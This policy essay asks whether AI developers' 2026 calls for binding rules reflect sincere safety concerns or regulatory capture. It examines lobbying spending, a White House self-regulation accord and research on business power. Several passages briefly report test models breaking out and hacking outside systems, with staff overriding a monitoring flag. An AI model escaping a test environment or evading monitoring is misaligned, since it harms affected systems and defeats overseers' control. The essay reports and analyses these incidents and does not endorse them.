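The usual explanation for wanting binding rules is that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Employees of the AI companies argued this in a public letter of 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier", according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter.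 The number of signatures grew from 1,134 in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* to more than 1,200 in Fortune (2026) and 1,324 by Willison's account.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, was unimpressed. "It is their company. They could just stop," he wrote, according to The Next Web.

The reply to Sinofsky is that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best for itself by not cooperating, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose that two developers can each race or slow down, and that one that slows alone loses $3 billion of profit to the other. An accident at either developer would cost each of them $20 billion. Each developer that slows cuts the chance of an accident by five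 percentage points, which is worth $1 billion to both itself and its competitor.

| | B races | B slows |
|---|---|---|
| A races | Neither gains | A gains $4 billion, B loses $2 billion |
| A slows | A loses $2 billion, B gains $4 billion | Each gains $2 billion |

If B slows, A makes $4 billion by racing and $2 billion by slowing. If B races, A breaks even by racing and loses $2 billion by slowing. So A races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. A law that makes both slow would leave each $2 billion better off than if both raced, so they should both want it.

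The result depends on these invented numbers. If an accident would cost each developer $80 billion, slowing alone would save it $4 billion and cost it $3 billion, so it would slow without any law. People who believe the worst forecasts about AI should therefore be the most willing to stop alone, unless they think this would barely reduce the danger because a less careful competitor would take the lead and have the accident instead. Amodei seems to think this. In September he wrote that not building the technology "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers" and deprives people of its benefits. Much of Anthropic's reasoning depends on this claim, which outsiders can't easily check.

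The same worry makes foreign developers a problem for the argument. The economist Christian Catalini, quoted in The Next Web, asked why China would wait for American developers that slowed down. In the example, if a third developer outside the law took $3 billion of profit from each of the two that slowed, those two would each lose $1 billion overall and be better off with no law. Even a sincere company should therefore want a rule that binds every developer able to catch up. But it has no such reason to bind a start-up years behind the frontier, unless the start-up's models are themselves dangerous.

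Developers could also agree among themselves to slow down. In September Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with competitors, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. American antitrust law makes this risky, because competitors who agree to hold back their products look like a cartel. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter cooperation on safety even when the cooperation clearly helps. According to an article in Lawfare, one market-leading developer has publicly said it expects to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably do the same, but it might not be able to arrange this privately without legal trouble.

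A coordinated slowdown by AI developers resembles a cartel in its incentives. Members of a cartel are also in a prisoner's dilemma, since each gains by secretly undercutting the others, and they too would like the state to punish cheats. A slowdown is different only if it protects the public from something. The collective-action argument therefore explains why a company that fears the danger would want a law, but it doesn't establish that the fear is justified.

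A developer also has a more selfish reason to care how its competitors behave, because when outsiders can't tell careful firms from careless ones, an accident at one firm hurts the reputation of all of them. The management scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett called this a "reputation commons", comparing it to a shared pasture that any one herder can ruin. AI companies seem to have this problem. Few people could explain how OpenAI's test environment differed from Anthropic's, and nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic had to disclose intrusions of its own. Amodei warned in September against dismissing the July incident as the failure of one company.

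A law that raises everyone's standards makes the next accident less likely at any company. Embedded evaluators might also help a careful company prove that it is careful, so that an accident elsewhere hurts it less. But a company could want both the law and the evaluators just because it feared being blamed for another company's accident, even if it did not fear a catastrophe.

Settled law would also help companies plan. Without a statute to apply, officials worried about a model can still pressure its developer or customers, as they considered doing in July with Chinese models. A developer about to spend billions on a training run might prefer a demanding test with a known pass mark to a milder one whose result depends on who is in office. In Part 2, Amodei wants any decision to block a model to follow a "well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

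Predictability probably isn't Anthropic's main aim, though. A company that mainly wanted predictability would ask Congress to override state laws and to shield companies that follow the federal rules from lawsuits. Amodei asks for neither. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as wanting a federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas and existing liability left as it is. OpenAI's July call for a national framework fits a desire for predictability better.

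### What the companies have already given up

Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, before Anthropic existed and so before he could profit from rules that protected it. This is good evidence that he believes what he says about the danger. The evidence of OpenAI's sincerity is weaker, since it lobbied against SB 53 only a year before it asked to extend the law.

Sacrifices are better evidence of concern than statements, because a company that was only pretending to worry would try to avoid sacrifices. Heath (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI also held back some internal work on a model called Astra until it had stronger security, and said the new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Altman and Brockman say the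 September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

It is hard to tell how large these costs were. Siddiqui reports that GPT-6 Astra was on sale by 11 September and had so many users that OpenAI had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT plan to save computing capacity. A company that short of chips may lose less than usual by pausing a training run, because it can use the chips to serve customers instead.

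Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) quotes Amodei as explaining that the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and adds that no particular security incident prompted the delay. The $20 billion developer in the earlier worked example would lose about $230 million in sales and $70 million in profit from a six-week delay in releasing a new model, which is a real sacrifice but small relative to its $4 billion profit.

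Investors didn't seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. One morning's trading proves little, and the price may have moved for other reasons. But if caution makes a company more valuable, a delay is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks.

Anthropic also adopted its own waiting period and will not use a new frontier model to improve future ones for 14 days, less than a quarter of the 60 days that Amodei proposes as the legal minimum. The gap is roughly what one would expect in a prisoner's dilemma, where a company should accept only a small handicap until its competitors accept the same one. But a company that wanted good publicity with little sacrifice would do the same, so the gap is not evidence for either motive over the other.

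Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz, who wants stricter rules than Amodei does, writes that Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the short term, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

The employees' views are useful evidence because most of them don't negotiate with governments. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote alongside the July letter that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", according to Axios. What employees tell journalists may be even better evidence. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting from late November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. A company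 would be unlikely to lobby by telling reporters that its best products are too dangerous to sell.

The July letter is weaker evidence. It committed nobody to anything, and chief executives signed it along with their staff. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces OpenAI's official response, in which the company put the need to slow down "at some point in the future". OpenAI paused its own training within about three weeks.

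Large developers don't all agree, either. Meta's chief executive told the New York Times that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web, although Meta's chief scientist signed the letter. His objection suggests that size alone doesn't make a company want regulation. But it is also consistent with the view that market leaders want regulation to protect themselves from competitors, because Meta doesn't lead the market in AI models.

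### When belief and profit coincide

A company can fear the danger and also profit from the rule. An expert cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez said that OpenAI's August request may partly be an attempt to prevent a catastrophe, and that it may also preserve the company's head start by hindering competitors. By then OpenAI had already paid for some of the security it wanted the law to require. A company loses almost nothing when the law requires what it already does, so it gains if even a few customers leave competitors that struggle to comply. But an honest company would make the same request, because it would have just learned from its own accident which safeguards everyone needs.

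Amodei is fairly open about the overlap between safety and commercial interest. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This follows from the prisoner's dilemma, in which a law is attractive because it keeps developers from losing customers by being careful. A company can therefore support such a law without choosing between its principles and its profits.

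Self-interest can affect which dangers a sincere person takes most seriously. In his July statement, Amodei asked for tests, tighter controls on chip sales to China, and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. The last two would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors and do little harm to Anthropic. He defends both on security grounds, writing that China can't build more powerful models than America's without American chips, and that distillation lets Chinese companies partly get around the shortage. He may well be right, but it is easier to be convinced by an argument when its conclusion is good for business. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible but still warns that restricting access to open models may favour large AI companies.

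The November proposals are harder to explain as self-interest. Amodei wants the government to be able to stop Anthropic's internal training runs, outsiders to work inside its offices, and the company to wait two or three months before it uses its best model for research. He would also leave it open to lawsuits even when it has followed all the rules. Anthropic could have asked for much less intrusive rules that still kept competitors out. Sacks called the plan regulatory capture anyway, arguing that start-ups couldn't afford it. Whether his objection holds depends on where Congress would set the threshold.

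A company can capture a rule even when everyone who works there is sincere, because the three conditions for capture don't include motive. A frightened company can overestimate the danger or ask for a remedy that doesn't work. Evidence of sincerity still helps lawmakers, mainly by giving them more reason to believe what companies tell them from private knowledge of their own models. It gives them much less reason to trust the companies' choice of rule.

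### The complaint that the proposals do too little

Some people who share the companies' fear think the companies are asking for too little. Lifland supports the risk assessments, tests and embedded evaluators, and agrees that the government should be able to block a model. But he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

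The AI Futures Project also estimated how much Amodei's waiting period would slow AI progress. If every developer's models waited 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, the full automation of AI research would come about two months later, and the automation of nearly all office work about three and a half to five months later. If the wait stayed at 14 days throughout, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model behind this estimate somewhat understates the effect.

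The effects are so small because research doesn't stop during the wait. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) point out that a company can continue with its best deployed model, which is only slightly behind the new one. They find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. These figures are not independent confirmation, because they come from the AI Futures Project's own model, and Lifland stresses that his estimates are very uncertain. Still, four months is about a third of the shorter delay in Amodei's September claim that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

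The waiting period is only one of his five principles, and an agency could lengthen it. The power to hold back a model until its safeguards catch up might cause much longer delays, depending on how strictly officials used it. Lifland doubts that they could use it well, because nobody can yet measure these risks precisely enough to avoid disputes over each model. He prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research, which would limit progress without requiring a separate judgement about each model.

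Amodei could sincerely fear AI and still ask for no more than his five principles, because he and Lifland disagree about the facts. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices, and that a pause would be infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland doesn't think researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence. Amodei's views also allow Anthropic to keep building and selling its models, while Lifland's would not.

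## The view that company influence mostly weakens regulation

Leading developers asked for binding rules several times between July and December 2026. They got a voluntary agreement instead, which they signed at the White House on 29 September. The third view of their role holds that industry influence usually leads to no law, a weak law, or, as here, a promise that companies will police themselves. A company that avoids a rule saves money even if its competitors avoid it too, so it can profit from its influence without making it harder for them to compete.

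*Law Proofing the Future*, by the law professor Gregory Dickinson, predicts by contrast that the largest technology companies will shape new technology laws in ways that entrench incumbents. Dickinson therefore wants legislatures to do less and leave most disputes to the courts. But if companies mostly use their influence to prevent regulation, a legislature that does less gives them what they want.

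### What experts and critics fear

Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They asked what regulatory capture would look like in American AI policy and how companies might bring it about. The experts worried mainly about a lack of regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals at the expense of others. These were the channels of influence that they mentioned most often:

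| Channel | How it works | Interviews that mentioned it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and remedies policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby officials and appeal to them directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies influence researchers, for example by funding them | 10 |
| Information management | Companies control what officials learn about the technology | 9 |
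| Cultural capture through status | Officials defer to companies because of their prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence press coverage | 7 |

Interviews record what well-placed people believe. An expert may see company staff at every hearing and still not know whether a bill would have been stronger without them. The counts measure how many experts raised a channel, not how much policy it changed. The interviews also predate the 2026 incidents, so the experts could not consider what companies asked for afterwards. They could consider Sam Altman's well-known suggestion to a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government consider licensing powerful models.

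Yew and Judge's *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that companies can use safety technology to influence regulation. Techniques such as encryption and synthetic data may help a company place its data practices outside existing rules, and a company's own evaluations of its models can steer officials towards standards that the industry controls. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument as a warning that technical claims about safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI firms.

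SB 53 fits this argument fairly well, because it mainly requires large developers to follow safety frameworks they wrote themselves. But developers' own tests may also be the best available, in which case a sensible regulator would start with them even if no company had lobbied. Yew and Judge identify a way for companies to gain from safety work, but we can't infer from their argument how often companies do the work for that reason.

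### What businesses tell federal agencies

Before making a rule, an American agency generally has to publish a draft, invite written comments from anyone and consider them. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has warned of "information capture", in which well-resourced firms gain an advantage by submitting large amounts of technical material. If this happens in AI policy, we would expect businesses to submit more technical evidence than other commenters.

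Tran and colleagues tested this on 40 sets of comments about AI submitted to ten federal agencies. They began with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after dropping short submissions, near-duplicates from mass campaigns, and files without usable text. They then used a language model to find every source each comment cited. In documents that the researchers had marked by hand, the model found 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on their format, and about four fifths of what it extracted was correct.

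Businesses cited fewer sources than most other organisations, and only private individuals cited fewer than businesses. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. At equal length, comments from governments, civil society groups, trade associations and universities cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

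About half of the comments from businesses cited the organisation's own work, a share not reliably different from that of other groups. 38 commenters, only ten of them businesses, made 55% of all such citations. But when businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

The study therefore finds little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators through information. It still faults businesses for citing so little evidence, which conflicts with their own calls for "evidence-based policymaking", and suggests that such calls may be a way to delay regulation. Trade associations cited legal sources at about three times the rate of individual businesses, and the study suggests that firms may make informal arguments themselves and leave the legal ones to their associations.

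Three features of the study limit what we can learn from it about leading developers. Its 709 business comments come from companies of every kind, so a few OpenAI or Google submissions hardly affect the averages. It counts citations and doesn't record what each commenter asked for. Most importantly for the third view, it includes only consultations that led to some government response, such as guidance or a report, so it would miss any case where industry persuaded an agency to drop the subject.

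Companies' comments are signed and public, so reading them would show what the companies want, but not whether the agency listened. Tran and colleagues cite research by Yackee and others which found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks that agencies often acknowledge a comment to protect themselves in court, so a company may have had no influence even on a rule that cites it many times.

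### OpenAI's change of position on SB 53

California is a better test because OpenAI took a position on a particular law, SB 53, and the law passed. In August 2025, while the legislature was considering the bill, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom proposing that California treat a developer as compliant if it had made a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice. Companies enter both voluntarily, so his proposal would have let a voluntary commitment replace a state duty.

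OpenAI lost that argument, though legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the wider industry. A year later, on 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend the same law to models still in development. The reversal is even odder because Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that OpenAI was open to licensing, a much stricter measure than the disclosure law the company opposed in 2025.

The third view can explain this if OpenAI supports strict rules while they are hypothetical and resists them once they are close to passing. The dates fit this explanation, since Congress had no licensing bill near a vote in 2023, whereas SB 53 was weeks away from the governor's desk in August 2025. The 2026 request was also unlikely to become law quickly because OpenAI made it ten days before California's legislative session ended on 31 August. Legislators would have had to attach the change to a bill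 already under way or wait for the next session.

But the July break-in had happened in between, and a company that changed its mind because of the break-in would ask for much the same extension that OpenAI did. OpenAI's behaviour in the next session should be more informative than the request. If it sends lobbyists to Sacramento to support a bill with penalties, that will be hard to explain under the third view. If it supports the idea but objects to each draft, it will be repeating the 2025 pattern.

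### What the lobbying money can tell us

Federal lobbying by AI companies grew rapidly in 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two companies spent a record $3.17 million between them in the second quarter. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, gives each company's spending for the first half of the year. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) and *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) give figures for the third quarter, which includes the July incident and the White House meeting.

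| Company | Period of 2026 | Federal lobbying | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | First half | $2.22 million | Nearly doubled |
| Anthropic | First half | $3.53 million | Nearly tripled |
| Google | First half | About $6.5 million | Similar to previous years |
| Microsoft | First half | About $5 million | Similar to previous years |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | Third quarter | About $7.5 million | Up 22% on the second quarter and nearly 60% on a year earlier |
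| Meta | Third quarter | $5.9 million | Most of any large technology company that quarter |

The growth rates are probably less exact than they look. A 22% rise to $7.5 million implies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter. If OpenAI and Anthropic spent $3.17 million of this, Nvidia spent about $3 million, which is hard to reconcile with Stan's report that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia.

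These sums are small compared with what a law might cost. At their third-quarter rate, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia would together spend $30 million a year on federal lobbying, less than any one of them would pay under the $50 million safety rule in the earlier worked example. A company could rationally spend this much for even a modest chance of softening such a rule.

It can be just as rational for a company to spend its lobbying money on getting a rule passed as on blocking it. American law requires companies to disclose how much they spend on lobbying and which issues they raise, but not which side they take. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". The same article notes that companies' positions vary and that some favour more oversight. Anthropic's lobbyists may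 have spent the summer asking for mandatory tests while Meta's opposed them, but the disclosures wouldn't show the difference. Meta spent slightly more in the third quarter than OpenAI and Anthropic combined in the first half of the year, so the companies with the strongest public demands for rules don't dominate lobbying spending.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave to political groups before the November elections. This is nearly five times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have spent on federal lobbying since the start of 2024. The donors include OpenAI and Anthropic, Altman and Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The organisation argues that they are copying the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily on elections to fend off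 strict regulation. For donors who want less regulation, that comparison supports the view that company influence mostly weakens it. But the total doesn't measure how strong the opposition to regulation is, because it combines donors who want different laws.

### The White House accord

The clearest example of soft regulation after the July incident is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September with leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord is two pages long, including a page for signatures.

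Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out what it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models. They should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
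3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord imposes no legal obligations or new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Under the accord, reports go to the company's own board, whereas SB 53 requires companies to send at least some reports to the state.

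The accord has a little force, since a company that ignores a public promise looks worse than one that never made it. Breaking the promise may also carry some legal risk. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that the aim is to give the public and "our customers" confidence in the technology. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive their customers, which might include a signatory that advertised its audits and never held them. But the commission would have to be willing to bring the case.

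The four layers probably would not have prevented the July break-in, since OpenAI's staff let the test go on after a monitoring tool had flagged it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI's executives had also dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. More monitoring helps little if managers can overrule it, and of the four layers, only the board committee has authority over the executives.

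The accord also counts against the view that leading developers used the incident to build a moat, at least so far. Only the six signatories made the promise, so it places no burden on smaller competitors. This could change if Congress later adopts the standards the six companies agree on at their meetings. Competitors would then have to comply with rules they had no part in writing, which would protect the six from competition.

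### Karpf's objection to self-regulation

Two weeks before the accord, Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, objected to self-policing in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a response to Amodei's September essay on slowing AI development. He accepts that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes. But he argues that every proposal in the essay benefits Anthropic, that Anthropic can revise the proposals when they become inconvenient, and that companies should not design their own oversight, however good their intentions.

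Karpf is most persuasive on embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compared with bank supervisors. He replies that bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and argues that an evaluator earning $80,000 for similar work alongside its staff would eventually apply for a job there. If evaluators earned as much as the staff, the money would come from people with a stake in the company. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic can revoke any authority over it held by METR, the evaluator Amodei named.

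Karpf overstates Amodei's faith in self-regulation, since Amodei wants governments to require embedded evaluators. The objection that a company can dismiss its evaluators would not apply if the law required the company to keep them.

A law requiring evaluators wouldn't by itself answer the objection about pay, as Karpf's own historical example suggests. He compares embedded evaluators with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001. He presents the case as what happens without government enforcement, but American securities law already required Enron to have an independent audit. Enron chose and paid its auditor, and Andersen also earned large consulting fees from the company. So a law that requires evaluators should also specify who selects and pays them, perhaps by charging every developer a fee and letting a public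 body make the appointments. The accord lets its signatories hire auditors on whatever terms they like.

Karpf also passes on a suggestion from Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, that the commission could enforce existing law against AI companies much more aggressively. Anyone who expects companies to dilute each new bill has good reason to prefer this, because it doesn't require one.

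### Whether a voluntary step leads to law

The companies reply that a voluntary agreement can come first and a law later. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu. Zuckerberg also called it a start, and an agreement the whole industry could accept. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. David Sacks, by contrast, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that he considered the job done.

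A company's reasons for signing depend on which of them it expects to be right. Let p be the chance of a binding law if the company does not volunteer, q the chance if it does, L the cost of the law to the company, and v the cost of the voluntary measures. A company that only wants to save money should volunteer if

(p − q) × L > v

Suppose a law would cost a company $50 million, the voluntary measures cost $5 million, and signing cuts the chance of the law from 40% to 20%. Signing then costs $5 million and saves an expected $10 million. If signing instead makes a law more likely, because officials learn what works and companies get used to audits, the same company should refuse. Amodei and Sacks can therefore both welcome the accord even if one expects it to make a law more likely and the other expects it to make one less likely.

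SB 53 is a fairly good precedent for the companies' reply. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Sixteen months later, the California law required large developers to publish such frameworks. The promise probably made the law easier to pass, since legislators could point out that they were asking for something the companies already did. But OpenAI lobbied against the law despite having made the promise.

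VandeHei and Allen found no new law by 2 December, but that was only nine weeks after the accord, with a national election in between, and Congress seldom acts that fast. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harms. Congress passes roughly 2% of bills introduced, so one would expect about two of the 99 to become law even if no company lobbied against them.

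The president's own views are another explanation for the lack of a law. Trump has pushed back on calls for new AI safety rules, and on the morning of the signing he vowed not to "stifle" the technology. His administration has almost certainly heard the companies' requests, judging from TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. If a government turns down rules that Anthropic and OpenAI publicly request, their influence does not obviously explain the missing law, unless their lobbyists say something different in private.

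It is more plausible that other parts of the industry weakened regulation. Meta, with its large lobbying budget, or Sacks, as an adviser to the president, may have made Trump more reluctant to regulate, but he might have been just as reluctant without them. A bill that had enough votes to pass until a particular company lobbied against it would be better evidence of capture.

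## Does a disaster strengthen or weaken leading firms?

Leading developers can exploit an incident only if they have enough influence afterward to shape the regulation that follows. Political scientists disagree about whether companies have that influence after a disaster. Some expect public attention to weaken companies, while others expect it to help whoever already has a proposal written, which may well be a company that knows the technology.

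### Two predictions

Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, studied the rules on company takeovers in Europe and Japan and concluded that managers usually win because voters and journalists pay little attention to takeover law. A politician who masters it gains few votes, so politicians tend to leave it to the managers. Culpepper's summary, quoted in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much attention the public and politicians pay to an issue.

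*Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, gives the example of a Dutch committee on takeover rules. Managers dominated the committee, and although it seemed to have failed, its results protected the defences against hostile takeovers that they most wanted to keep.

Culpepper thinks managers get their influence from skilled lobbying and legislators' deference, not from campaign donations. If that holds for AI, the industry's election spending matters less than most legislators' reliance on developers to judge safety tests. A disaster should then reduce companies' power, because voters start to care and deference becomes risky for politicians.

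The opposite prediction comes from work on policy windows, the short periods when a problem has enough attention for the law to change. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that a "focusing event" can push an issue to the top of the agenda. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) notes that he used the term broadly, for anything from a disaster to a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland later limited it to sudden, fairly uncommon disasters. They must do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, mostly to a particular place or group, and policymakers and the public must learn of them at the same time.

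The July break-in fits most of this definition, especially the part about greater future harm. It looked less rare once Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents. Culpepper, Lee and Shandler drop the condition about timing, since Goldman Sachs saw the 2008 crash coming before the public did. Their looser definition suits AI better, because a developer may know about an incident weeks before anyone else.

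After a disaster, people with a proposal ready have an advantage. Roberta Romano, a critic of laws passed in a crisis, argues in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* that legislators who feel they must act quickly adopt ready-made proposals from people to whom they give access, and leave agencies to work out the rest. Leading AI developers have that access, and in June, a month before the break-in, Amodei had published a plan for audits and a power to block models.

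But outsiders can prepare too. In Grossmann's interview *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy* (2026), Culpepper credits California's privacy law partly to a property developer who gathered signatures, pushed legislators to act and kept fighting interest groups after the law passed. Scott Wiener's vetoed bill, SB 1047, is also a ready-made proposal that leading developers did not write. So under the theory of policy windows, leading firms should gain only if they are better prepared than everyone else.

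The two predictions also partly concern different outcomes. Culpepper asks whether an industry gets the policies it wants, whereas entrenchment depends on whether leading firms gain an advantage over their competitors. A disaster could lead to rules that the whole industry dislikes but that still leave its largest firms better off relative to smaller ones.

### Whether scandals change what voters want

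Culpepper's prediction depends on voters reacting to news of a scandal. For *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee surveyed 27,673 people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States in 2020. About 17,500 of them took part in the main experiment. Some read a news article about a real scandal at a large bank, while a control group read about an ordinary company such as Office Depot. Participants then rated six statements, such as that bank executives who take excessive risks should face jail. The researchers combined the ratings into a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the strongest support for regulation.

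Reading about a scandal raised support by 0.10 to 0.13 points, depending on the version of the article. This is roughly equivalent to one reader in ten moving up a full point and the rest not moving. The version about how the bank had captured its regulators had about the same effect as the one that only described the misconduct.

The researchers repeated the test later that year with scandals at other banks and found a smaller effect, 0.06 points. The results for individual countries were unstable. Britain showed a clear effect only in the second test, Germany and the United States only in the first, and Switzerland in neither.

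Weeks of headlines might change opinion much more than one article does, but an article's effect might also fade quickly. The experiment measured opinions, and a legislature can ignore a small change in opinion if voters don't care much about the issue.

Culpepper, Lee and Shandler tested how people responded to news coverage of the 2018 Facebook scandal, in which the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused data on Facebook's users. In France, Germany, Britain and the United States, people who read the coverage became more supportive of regulating technology companies and thought the issue more important. Anger accounted for some of the change in support.

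The July break-in may have angered people less than the Facebook scandal did, because its main victim was a company and the harm was small. Later news that OpenAI's staff had let the test continue after a warning is closer to an ordinary corporate scandal.

### Which lobbyists a government listens to

Even if voters demand action, politicians decide what form it takes. *Influence, affluence and media salience* used 183 surveys of lobbyists on 41 European Union policy issues and found that money buys influence, but how much depends on media coverage. The researchers had expected money to help most out of public view. Newman (2016) argues in *Transnational Policy-Making, Issue Salience, and the Development of Privacy Regulation* that rising attention to European privacy law made leaders protect their legitimacy, which gave civil society groups a chance to influence policy.

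*Lobbying under Pressure* (Woll, 2013) draws on about a dozen interviews about the EU's 2010 directive on hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds for institutions and the wealthy. Before the 2008 crisis, the responsible EU commissioner had repeatedly ruled out regulating them. Once hedge funds became front-page news, their managers asked for an exemption and didn't get one. A British official remembered a crowded Treasury meeting with "guys worth hundreds of millions sitting on the floor" who were sure that the law could never happen.

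But other financial firms found the public attention useful. Hedge funds had begun to compete with ordinary mutual funds, which EU rules had covered since 1985. Some French mutual-fund companies wanted hedge funds to bear the same costs, and opposed licensing funds based outside the EU to sell throughout it. The French government sided with them against the wishes of French banks and private equity firms. Woll explains that the request suited President Sarkozy, who was campaigning against unregulated finance and wanted an alliance with Germany. She concludes that public attention changed which lobbyists the government listened to, but did not make lobbying matter less.

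The French companies won only part of what they wanted, since funds from outside the EU had to wait until 2015 to apply but were not excluded permanently. Hedge funds also benefited when a proposed cap on funds' borrowing was dropped from the text. The European Parliament's lead negotiator held 198 meetings with industry. This is only one case, and the French government might have taken the same position without any lobbying.

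If Woll is right, whether a developer gets what it requests after an incident depends on whether the request suits what the government already wants. The Trump administration was wary of both Chinese technology and new regulation before July 2026, so it should be more receptive to warnings about Chinese models than to requests for binding rules, even when both come from the same company. Events up to December fit this prediction fairly well.

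### Lobbying over bank capital

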